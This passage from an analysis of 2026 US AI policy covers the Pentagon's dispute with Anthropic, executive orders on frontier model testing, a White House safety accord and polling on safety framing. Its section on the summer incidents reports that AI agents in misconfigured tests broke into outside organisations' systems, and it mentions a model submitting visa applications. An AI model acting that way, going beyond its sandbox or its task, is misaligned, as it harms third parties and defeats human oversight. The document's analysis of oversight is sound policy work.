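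Even so, critics kept questioning that patriotism. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 Sacks called Amodei's approach "hubristic" and repeated the capture charge, and that another critic worried Amodei's gloomy picture of AI would endanger American leadership. The Daily Wire's *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World's Global Superpowers*, an opinion piece by Nathan Leamer of the advocacy group Build American AI, makes all three kinds of reply. Leamer argues that most businesses do not need the best model, and that one with 80 percent of the capability at 20 percent of the price would win more customers. China could therefore dominate world markets with cheap open models while America protects its frontier models. This is a good argument, and Anthropic could answer it with sales figures. Leamer then repeats the capture charge, saying that Anthropic wants rules to entrench its market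 position. Finally, he warns that its policies could let adversaries fill the vacuum and adds, "Maybe that is what Anthropic wants." He offers no evidence for this suggestion, and his argument about prices does not depend on it.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The government also took formal action against Anthropic. The dispute began when the company asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger the systems that depend on them.

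The government made parallel designations under two laws, and the challenges to them went to separate courts. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

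The two results can both be correct. A retaliation claim depends on why officials acted, and a government can usually defeat one by showing that it would have done the same without the speech. The appeals majority was persuaded that a risk existed. But a real risk can exist even when officials act to punish speech, so judges looking at different parts of the record could reach different conclusions.

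The risk is real, because a supplier that can alter or withdraw a model could affect a military operation. Trump's June 2026 directive on national security AI tries to prevent this. But any company that hosts or updates its own model has similar power over it. If this were the Pentagon's whole reason, officials would have to treat Anthropic's competitors as risks too, or explain how those companies' contracts removed the danger. They could also have asked Anthropic to promise not to change a model without notice, and dealt with the argument about autonomous weapons and surveillance separately.

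### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

ABC News also reported that by September 2026 the government had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models. This was probably the "export control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5" described on Anthropic's website, although that notice names two models. Neither source gives the government's reason or connects the suspension to the Pentagon dispute.

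Export controls normally restrict what foreigners can obtain, so the choice of law suggests a concern about who could use the models, but it is weak evidence about motive. Officials could have had solid grounds for alarm, in which case they were acting on a safety objection of their own against a company that wanted to sell its product. They could also have held a disfavoured company to a standard they didn't apply to others. A claim that the ban was punishment would need evidence that a rival kept selling an equally capable model.

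The episode supports Trump's argument that the government already held great power over AI companies, because it shows that a directive can shut off a model for everybody. But if officials used the directive because they thought the models were dangerous, that is hard to reconcile with his claim that the risks are a hoax. A company can prepare for a published rule that states which results will block a release, but not for an order whose grounds it learns only on the day. Critics also can't tell whether officials applied those grounds evenly.

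### A safety objection or a contract dispute

Anthropic's conditions for the Pentagon were both contract terms and objections to possible harm. A customer is free to refuse a supplier's limits on how it may use a product, and elected officials and the commanders who answer to them have a better claim than a private company to decide how the country fights. But the limit on autonomous weapons addressed the risk that a model might choose the wrong target with no person there to stop it. The surveillance limit concerned civil liberties, which can be harmed even when the model works perfectly.

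The Pentagon's response went beyond an ordinary contract dispute. A buyer who dislikes the terms would ordinarily end the talks and hire someone else, and Anthropic would have lost only the contract. The Pentagon instead declared the company a risk, a label that could affect its business with other customers. The California court's finding of retaliation is the best evidence that officials meant to punish the company for what it had said, because a judge reached it after hearing the government's side. The strongest support for a lawful security basis, though, comes from the appeals ruling, and it applies to at least one of the designations. It is reasonable to conclude that a dispute over terms started the conflict, and that the government also penalised an objection in at least one of the two designations.

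Patriotism is only part of the explanation. The Pentagon would resist a supplier's veto under any president, and Sacks's remarks about Biden's former staff suggest that party loyalty made the company more likely to be targeted. But a supplier-risk label also makes the suggestion of disloyalty official, somewhat as the 1954 hearing on the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer did when it led to the loss of his security clearance. After the rulings, other AI companies with doubts about a military use of their models have to consider that they could lose a contract, and also that the government could call them a danger to the country and an appeals court could agree.

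## How the White House responded to the AI security incidents of 2026

In 2025 the Trump administration could dismiss most warnings about AI as speculation. JD Vance called them hand-wringing, and Howard Lutnick told the government's testers to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks. In 2026 two of the risks appeared in AI companies' own models. In the spring, Anthropic's Mythos model proved very good at finding the software flaws that let hackers into computer networks. In the summer, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. The events of 2026 are therefore a fair test of whether a visible failure can make officials take a dismissed objection seriously again.

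Mythos supported the objection about misuse, because a criminal or a foreign government could use such a model to attack a hospital or a bank. The break-ins supported a different objection, about loss of control, because nobody had told the agents to attack those particular systems. An official can accept the first objection and still regard the second as science fiction, as Trump roughly did for most of the year.

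### The order cancelled in May

Mythos changed how government officials discussed AI, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), and OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5-Cyber added to their concern. White House staff prepared an executive order. In an early outline, they proposed asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models 90 days before public release.

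Trump cancelled the signing ceremony on 21 May. *Artificial intelligence policy* (2026), a blog post, quotes him explaining that "We're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead". A blog is a weak source for a presidential quotation, but Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* also reports that he said the earlier version of the order could have hurt American competitiveness.

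David Sacks, who had left his White House post but still advised Trump, had phoned the president beforehand. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster relaying Politico's reporting, says Sacks warned that the order would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. The call surprised White House staff, who thought he supported the order. Sacks reportedly also argued that a voluntary review could "harden into de facto licensing", which a later administration might abuse.

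These are separate arguments. The first depends on how long the review takes and how close China is. The second concerns the power of the federal government, and a libertarian could make it even if China had no AI companies. Since Sacks used both, the cancellation doesn't show which mattered more. Axios also reported that Trump was "not keen" on the order, so the call may only have confirmed what he already thought.

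Sacks's objection to the safeguard fared strikingly well. He reached the president before the decision, and the president cancelled the order and later signed one that met some of Sacks's demands. Few safety objections received similar treatment in 2025 or 2026.

### What Trump signed on 2 June

Twelve days later Trump signed a version that asked for 30 days of early access instead of 90. Reports disagree about how much else had changed. Defense One describes less federal oversight than in the cancelled proposal, while Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the signed text "nearly identical" to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. Both can be right, because the leaked draft contained the 90-day window and the same plan for sharing information about software flaws, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*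 (2026). The drafters could have kept most of the wording and shortened the early-access period, which was the number companies cared about.

Most of the order concerns cyber defence. It gave the Pentagon and the committee responsible for national security systems 30 days to take steps to protect their networks. It also told civilian agencies to help hospitals, banks and utilities get AI tools for finding weaknesses, and set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials could share information about flaws and fix them. It directed the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

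The part about frontier models works in stages:

1. Within 60 days, agencies develop a classified set of tests that measure how good a model is at hacking.
2. They decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".
3. The National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects the government's own secrets, determines which models qualify.
4. Developers of those models may choose to give the government up to 30 days' access before release, and to let some operators of critical infrastructure in early too.

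A developer can decline at the last stage, and the order contains no penalty for doing so. Axios reports that some people in the negotiations wanted compulsory testing, but Sacks secured a voluntary version with a shorter window, limited to advanced models.

He and Ryan Baasch, the deputy director of the National Economic Council, also pushed for a clause under which nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model. The clause stops an agency from citing this order as its authority for a licence, but it does not repeal any power an agency has under another law, and Congress or a later president could still create a licensing system. Defense One reads the clause more broadly, as forbidding agencies to impose such requirements.

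Cutting the window from 90 days to 30 probably mattered more to defenders than the clause did. Early access is meant to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers can use the same model to find them. A software maker has to write a repair, test it and persuade its customers to install it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, ordinarily gives a maker 90 days to do this before publishing the details. Thirty days is enough to find many flaws but may leave a rural hospital very little time to fix them. Jack Clark told Congress that one Anthropic team would need about 30 days to check a single model for hidden behaviour.

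In both versions, the White House therefore accepted the objection that AI could help attackers, and agreed that officials should see a powerful model before everyone else. Neither version's tests covered biological weapons, and neither version addressed models that carry out attacks on their own. The June version also addressed the industry's objections about delay and licensing.

The White House said in its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* that its one goal was that "the best and safest tech is deployed rapidly" against threats. A White House document on AI would probably not have included the word "safest" a year earlier. But the stated goal assumes that the safest model can also be deployed rapidly. It gives no guidance for a model that is powerful, useful and unsafe, which is the kind of model safety tests are meant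 to find.

### A rulebook that companies could not read

Agencies had until 1 August to finish the tests and the voluntary framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that by 6 August officials had gone through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies but would not publish it. Smaller developers complained that Washington was creating a licensing regime.

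That is close to what Sacks had predicted in May, though the secrecy did more to cause it than the review itself. Suppose a start-up trains a model that is good at finding software flaws. If it cannot see the threshold or how officials interpret the results, it does not know whether its model is covered, or whether releasing the model without their agreement will offend an agency whose contracts it wants. The safest course is to ask permission, even though no rule requires it. A large developer that has already discussed the framework with officials has an easier choice.

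Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who had proposed a three-year preemption bill in June, was now co-sponsoring the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of frontier models under civilian leadership. She argued that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Her objection applies even if the tests are strict, because an outside researcher who suspects that a secret test missed something has no way to say what.

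Staffing was another obstacle. The order relied on the U.S. Tech Force, a programme to recruit technical experts into government, to add cyber defence staff. Defense One reports that the programme had brought in ten employees by late May.

### The summer's break-ins and the argument about pace

While agencies were setting up tests of how attackers might use AI, companies began disclosing incidents involving their own agents. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt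 at concealment. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents of their own (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

It is fair to call these incidents human errors, since somebody connected a test to the internet by mistake. But a test environment is itself a safeguard, and the models did damage when it failed. The incidents show that a model can misjudge its situation and attack a stranger's computer, though not that AI will escape human control for good. When Congress discussed such attacks in 2025, they were still laboratory findings or hypotheticals.

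On 12 September Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety together, the Associated Press reported that month in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that competitive pressure does not justify recklessness and that safety work need not wait for a waiver. The lawsuit, brought by chatbot subscribers, alleged that the executives' public support for slowing down was itself an illegal agreement.

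Altman's position is the more demanding one for OpenAI, because it removes the excuse that a company cannot be careful until its rivals are. OpenAI's record that month was mixed. Altman said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". On 29 September, while Altman was speaking at a product launch, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems. Both facts come from *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

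Trump first responded to the calls for restraint by posting that the fear of an AI takeover was a hoax. Two weeks later he invited the executives to the White House.

### The accord of 29 September

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence consists of one page of commitments and one page of signatures. Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it.

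The accord says that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish four layers of control, which Mascellino describes:

- **Internal controls** watch what a model can do and how well it is aligned, both in training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also make sure that models do not hack or enter systems "in unintended ways".
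- **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they find.
- **An external auditor** or evaluator, independent of the company, assesses the same controls.
- **A committee of independent directors** receives reports from everyone below and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks use a similar arrangement to catch fraud and bad loans, with each layer checking the one before. If one manager ignores a warning, it can still reach the board through another route. This might have helped at OpenAI, if the Times report is right about the warnings.

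But a bank also has government examiners, who can demand its records and order it to stop a practice. The accord has no equivalent and creates no new legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). If a company writes an easy standard, its auditor can truthfully report that the company meets it.

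One possible route to enforcement is the American law that forbids companies to deceive their customers. The Federal Trade Commission has pursued firms for breaking public promises about privacy, and it could perhaps do the same to a company that announced an independent audit and never had one. But this would punish only the false statement, and a company could avoid the penalty by promising less.

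The accord also calls for the signatories to meet regularly and agree on standards, which is part of what Amodei had wanted an antitrust waiver for. The president's signature does not change antitrust law, and private plaintiffs can still sue. But the Justice Department would find it awkward to prosecute the signatories for meetings the president had requested.

Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Sacks wrote that, thanks to Trump, the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Both descriptions are consistent with the accord's text, which states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. The same day, Ted Cruz blocked the Senate bill that would have made some similar measures compulsory.

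Compared with the two versions of the cyber order, the accord accepts more objections and gives the government less to do about them.

| Objection | Cancelled May version | Order of 2 June | Accord of 29 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers could use AI to break into networks | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Officials should see a powerful model before release | 90 days | 30 days, if the company agrees | Not among the four layers |
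| AI could help make biological or chemical weapons | Outside its cyber tests | Outside its cyber tests | Accepted |
| A model might attack systems on its own | Not addressed | Not addressed | Accepted |
| Someone outside the company should check its work | Government tests | Classified government tests | An auditor the company hires |
| The law should require safeguards | No | No, and it authorises no licences | No, though a law may follow |
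| Development is too fast | No | No | No |

The June order addressed the threat from hackers, which Mythos had made officials worry about, and the later accord addressed models acting on their own, which alarmed them after the break-ins. Officials seem to have accepted each objection soon after an incident made it hard to deny. The accord's mention of biological and chemical risks is an exception, because no disaster of that kind had happened. No single incident could show in the same way that AI development as a whole is too fast, which may be one reason officials did not accept that objection.

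### Renaming AI as "super intelligence"

The White House published *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which shortens "super intelligence" to SI, the same day Trump signed the renaming order. He had tried out the name at the United Nations a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence. According to Stanciuc, more than 50,000 people voted, 65 percent of them for "super", and the order cites no other consultation.

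The order covers letters, websites, reports and press statements, but exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. For now, it defines super intelligence (SI) as anything that meets the US statutory definition of AI. That definition includes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by people, so it could cover email filters.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had until 28 November to draft a new definition of AI for Congress and to advise whether it should replace the one in the statute. The legal definition, and the scope of any law that depends on it, will stay the same until Congress passes a new one.

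The new name makes one safety objection harder to express. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, which may not exist yet, and some of them want governments to ban it until they know how to control it. As the government now uses the term, a ban on "super intelligence" would cover all AI, including email filters. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, had to explain to readers that the accord's title refers to AI in general. There is no sign that Trump chose the term to weaken the objection, and he seems to have just wanted a grander word. But critics will need another term for the future danger they want to prevent, because its usual name has become a patriotic name for today's products.

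### The task force's first two months

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. He wrote that its purpose was to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in a technology that many people consider bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and to protect Americans' interests. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026) also lists the groups they are supposed to consult, which include consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies.

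The first case came within days. A State Department spokesman said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. This prompted the task force's first "action" (Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*), a warning to companies that its leaders would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

This sounds stricter than the accord, but the leaders did not say how late a notification must be to count as delayed. Without a fixed reporting deadline like those in the California and New York laws, a company cannot tell whether it has satisfied the task force. The task force has also announced no penalty.

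At its meeting on 15 October, the task force adopted its charter and started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Michael will build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its restrictions). The task force also asked the president's scientific advisers for a report on risk, with "model control and accountability" as one of its three subjects. Trump's officials were therefore asking scientists to study whether people can control AI models a month after he had called an AI takeover a hoax. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

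Anthropic then did part of what Amodei had asked the whole industry to do. On 30 November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

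Anthropic's six-week training delay equals 45 percent of the 93-day lead that Raschka calculated. The United States need not lose any of that lead, however, because OpenAI and Google are still building frontier models. Unless they stop too, the delay mostly hurts Anthropic and does little harm to the country. The delay may also gain little time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December 2026 that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay's value depends mainly on what Anthropic fixes in the meantime.

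The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the White House published one after the task force met the six companies. According to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to convene its independent board committee.

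The pledges are still voluntary, so the White House depends on the six companies' cooperation, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The audits could nevertheless start more than a year before the first compulsory audits under the Illinois law, which begin in 2028 and which the state can punish companies for refusing.

### A condition of winning, or a promise that binds nobody

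One reading of the year is that safety gained acceptance in American policy once companies and officials began to describe it as part of winning. Huang, sitting beside Trump at the signing, said, "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned." If customers and allies will not buy models that break into other people's computers, a country that wants to lead has to prevent such break-ins. This explains why the list of accepted objections grew between June and September while Trump's language about leadership stayed the same, and why he could sign an accord on alignment two weeks after ridiculing people who worry about it. He could present the accord as an American achievement, and he compared it to a constitution.

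The second reading is that the White House accepted safety objections only when doing so imposed no binding requirements. In June the negotiators rejected compulsory testing. The accord added alignment and outside audits but created no legal duty, and the December timetable set dates without any consequence for missing them. On this reading, officials accepted new objections easily because doing so required so little of the companies.

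The second reading fits the sequence better, but it needs a correction, because the administration did sometimes compel companies. Trump's June directive on national security AI requires agencies to insist on controllable systems from their suppliers, and the government used export controls to suspend access to two of Anthropic's models. The White House preferred contracts, which cover only what the government buys, and individual orders, which let officials decide each case. It avoided a published rule that applied to every frontier developer and protected the public.

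Distrust of permanent regulators explains that preference more directly than patriotism does. A president who wanted to win a race might well choose a clear rule, which companies can plan around, over a secret framework and sudden suspensions. Sacks expressed this distrust when he warned about licensing, and in the days after the cancellation he called "unnecessary regulation" the biggest threat to American innovation. The companies also had an interest in light terms. The race with China gave all of them a reason that Trump was willing to state in public, and he gave that reason in May.

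The two readings imply different responses to the first bad audit. Suppose an auditor finds in January that a company's controls would not stop its new model from leaving a test environment, and that repairs will take two months. If safety is a condition of winning, the company should hold the model back, and the White House should support it even if a competitor releases first. If safety counts only when it does not delay a release, the company will release the model and promise to do better. The task force's 120 days end on 12 February 2027, twelve days after the board reviews are due, so its members could learn which companies kept their promises before deciding whether promises are enough.

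## Whether patriotic appeals change public support for safety rules

Donald Trump gave the American lead over China as his reason for cancelling the May order on AI testing, and in September he claimed that only China was happy about the alarm over AI. Such appeals might persuade voters that safety rules are unpatriotic, in which case politicians who reject the rules are following public opinion. Or they might mainly influence officials, who then reject rules that most voters want.

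An experiment can test the first possibility by randomly assigning people to read different messages. Because the groups start out alike, a later difference in their opinions probably comes from the messages. An ordinary poll measures people's opinions without identifying what caused them.

### Experiments on the race narrative

The closest experiment is eight years old. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* comes from a survey of 2,000 American adults that the research group, then at Oxford, ran in June 2018. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. A control group read nothing more, and each of the others read one short news article:

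- The nationalist article said the country should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- The risk article said the arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The "common humanity" article gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then rated two statements. One was that the US should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the US should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if it had to give up some advantages.

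The nationalist article did little to change either answer. Only the risk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent. Hawking's article gave much the same warning but had little effect, so the result may have depended on Musk or on the details of the text.

The experiment is a weak test of national-greatness framing. The control group had also read about an arms race, so GovAI measured the added effect of a nationalist article on people already thinking about the race. The article appealed to rivalry more than to pride. Participants gave their views on military spending and diplomacy, not on rules for American companies.

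Warnings about a Chinese threat can change Americans' views on subjects other than AI safety. In *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?*, researchers showed people real warnings about China and randomly varied whether the messenger was a Democrat or a Republican. The warnings raised support for an assertive foreign policy by similar amounts in both parties, regardless of the messenger's party. This doesn't show that such warnings reduce support for AI safety rules, because a voter can want both a tougher policy toward Beijing and safety tests at home.

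Two large experiments from 2026 concern different questions. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to learn why AI had not become a strongly polarizing issue. They examined what people know about automation and what economic effects they expect from it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested which features people in seven countries want in AI regulation. Support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States, so it was high in both countries supposedly racing to develop AI. Political ideology did not predict support.

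No large experiment seems to have isolated the effect of patriotic language about AI on support for a safety rule. In a simple design, researchers would give one group an appeal to national pride, another a warning about Chinese weapons and a third a neutral description, then ask all three about the same 90-day test. Until someone does this, there is no proof either way on whether national-greatness framing turns the public against safety rules.

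### Polls that make people choose

Polls can still show whether a majority favors speed. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that in a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 percent preferred speed even if it meant fewer rules. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, who had led the federal commission that wanted to "win the AI competition". The think tank therefore had no obvious interest in finding that Americans would rather go slower.

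In the same survey, 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59 percent of Americans held both views, since that is the smallest possible overlap between the two groups.

Gallup's wording somewhat favoured safety. Gallup asked whether the government should "maintain" rules, though hardly any federal safety rules for frontier models existed. It also combined AI safety with data security, which is popular in its own right, and the choice it offered did not mention China.

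Other pollsters did mention China. Balara (2025) reported a Fox News survey that contrasted a careful approach with rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, described a survey in which Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter rules that might lose the US its lead. A third poll, *Trump and AI* (2026), did not mention China but is useful because it surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September 2026, just after Trump's posts attacking AI's critics.

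| Poll | Choice offered | For safety | For speed or innovation | Party differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | "Maintain rules for AI safety and data security" though development slows, or develop AI "as quickly as possible" with fewer rules | 80% | 9% | Democrats 88% for safety, Republicans and independents 79% |
| Balara, December 2025 | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 | 2 in 10 | Majorities in all groups for caution; Republicans keener on speed than Democrats |
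| Swartz, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead, or looser ones | Majority | Minority | More Republicans for stricter rules than against |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" | 76% | 12% | Democrats 80% for safety, Republicans 73%, independents 77% |

Naming China may slightly increase support for speed. The share choosing speed was about twice as large in the Fox poll as in Gallup's, though Fox surveyed voters rather than all adults, and almost none of its respondents were undecided. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling effort, concluded from an older survey that the prospect of Chinese leadership "can soften support for restrictions", though only a minority in that survey wanted rapid development.

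Democrats and Republicans differ more on how serious AI's risks are than on whether safety or innovation should come first. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans called the risks very serious, a gap of 24 points. In *Trump and AI*, the gap on whether to put safety or innovation first was 7 points. These results are consistent, since people can want safety precautions without considering the risks very serious.

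Trump's September attacks allow a rough before-and-after comparison. In July, YouGov found that 56 percent of Republicans and 68 percent of Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports 54 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats in an AP-NORC poll taken about ten days after the attacks. The Republican figure barely changed, but the polls are hard to compare because they asked different questions, and there was alarming news between them. Trump may have stopped Republican concern from rising as Democratic concern did.

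Trump may also have more influence later. In *Trump and AI*, 77 percent of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40 percent approved of his AI policy and 42 percent were unsure. Those who are unsure can still take their party's view once they learn what it is.

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but not above everything else. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43 percent considered American leadership extremely or very important, while 79 percent in Gallup's poll called it "important", without a qualifier such as "very". *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll gave high priority to keeping AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half did so for competing with China.

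### One argument with two rebuttals

The race argument does much better against some rebuttals than others. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* paired two rebuttals with the argument that the country should build more data centres to boost the economy, create jobs and "stay competitive with countries like China".

The first argument accepted more data center construction but called for protecting consumers and the environment and making technology companies pay their fair share. It beat the China argument by 44 points. The second argument proposed to "slow or stop the rampant construction of data centers" because of their costs, and won by only 4 points.

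The rebuttals differ in tone as well as in what they propose, since the second also complains about making "tech billionaires even richer". Data centres are also a different issue from frontier models. But AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a similar result with a smaller change in wording. The institute, which favours stronger AI safeguards, offered 1,007 likely voters a ban on local data centres. When the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, 57 percent chose the ban, compared with 38 percent when the alternative was data centres with safety standards.

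An opponent of safety rules therefore has good reason to describe every rule as a halt to American progress. Someone who wants a 30-day test is better off presenting it as a condition for going ahead, as Maria Cantwell did in the Senate.

Presenting AI safety as national security seems less useful for persuading the public than for persuading agencies. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 71 percent of voters supported mandatory safety testing before release, but 59 percent supported national security testing by the government. Support for the security version was lower among both Republicans (65 percent, compared with 72) and Democrats (56 percent, compared with 72). The questions also differed in who would do the testing, so the word "security" may not have caused the gap.

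### Patriotic arguments for restraint

Patriotism can also support safety rules. A spring 2025 essay in UnHerd divided the forces around Trump into technology accelerationists, national security hawks and a populist right that distrusts both Silicon Valley and foreign wars. Ted Cruz put the nationalist case for building AI bluntly when he said that if there must be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese", but the populists object to such robots no matter who owns them.

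Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, expects a superintelligence "far more intelligent, far more creative, far more powerful than human beings". The broadcaster Tucker Carlson called AI a "threat to human civilization" and said, "If it's bad for people we should strangle it in its crib." Many religious conservatives in this camp think it is heresy for engineers to try to build "machine gods". Others remember how free trade took jobs from factory towns and expect AI to do the same. They define the nation by its families and workers, so they don't think a company makes the country great by beating China if it also puts Americans out of work.

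Senator Josh Hawley made a similar argument at the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025. He said the AI revolution was working against the liberty and worth of ordinary working people, and so against America's ideals. His bills show which objections are compatible with this kind of patriotism. He and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory federal testing of the most advanced systems, including tests for loss of control, and a ban on AI companions for children. He and Mark Warner proposed that companies report the jobs they cut because of AI.

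These bills deal with harms to workers, children and human authority, all of which a patriot can describe as harms to Americans. Other objections are harder to frame this way. Conservatives often see complaints about algorithmic discrimination as progressive, and harm to people abroad gives someone who puts America first no special reason to object. Patriotic appeals could either raise or lower support for international limits. Populists who fear a war over Taiwan might welcome a deal with Beijing, but they may also resent foreign inspectors in American data centres.

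The populist version can also avoid the merits. UnHerd describes a movement that sees AI's builders as well-paid, liberal Californians who are risking other people's lives and livelihoods. This turns the charge of disloyalty against the developers, but it is equally weak evidence about their models.

Safety advocates may not need patriotism to reach conservatives. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned dials to record their reactions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one message in favour of guardrails worked with all of them. It began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with possible catastrophes. The groups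 were small and there was no random assignment, so the tests cannot show how a patriotic version would have compared.

### How officials can disregard the majority

Voter demand does not explain why officials were giving up safety rules. The week after Trump's June order made early government access to frontier models voluntary, an AI Policy Institute poll found that voters preferred required review to voluntary review by 65 percent to 22. Only 16 percent of voters, and 20 percent of Republicans, wanted to bar states from regulating AI, although the White House had asked Congress in March to stop states from regulating AI development.

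They could ignore the majority with little electoral risk because few people base their vote on the issue. In Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 4 percent of voters named AI as the first or second most important issue facing the country. Voters also had no obvious party to reward. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither.

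The race narrative appears to influence officials more than the public. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, told Transformer that it is an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". This is an insider's impression, like Marc Andreessen's account of changing policymakers' minds in private. The polls rule out popular demand as the reason officials rejected the rules, but they don't show whether the reason was the race narrative, donors' interests or a general dislike of regulation.

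### AI in the 2026 midterm campaign

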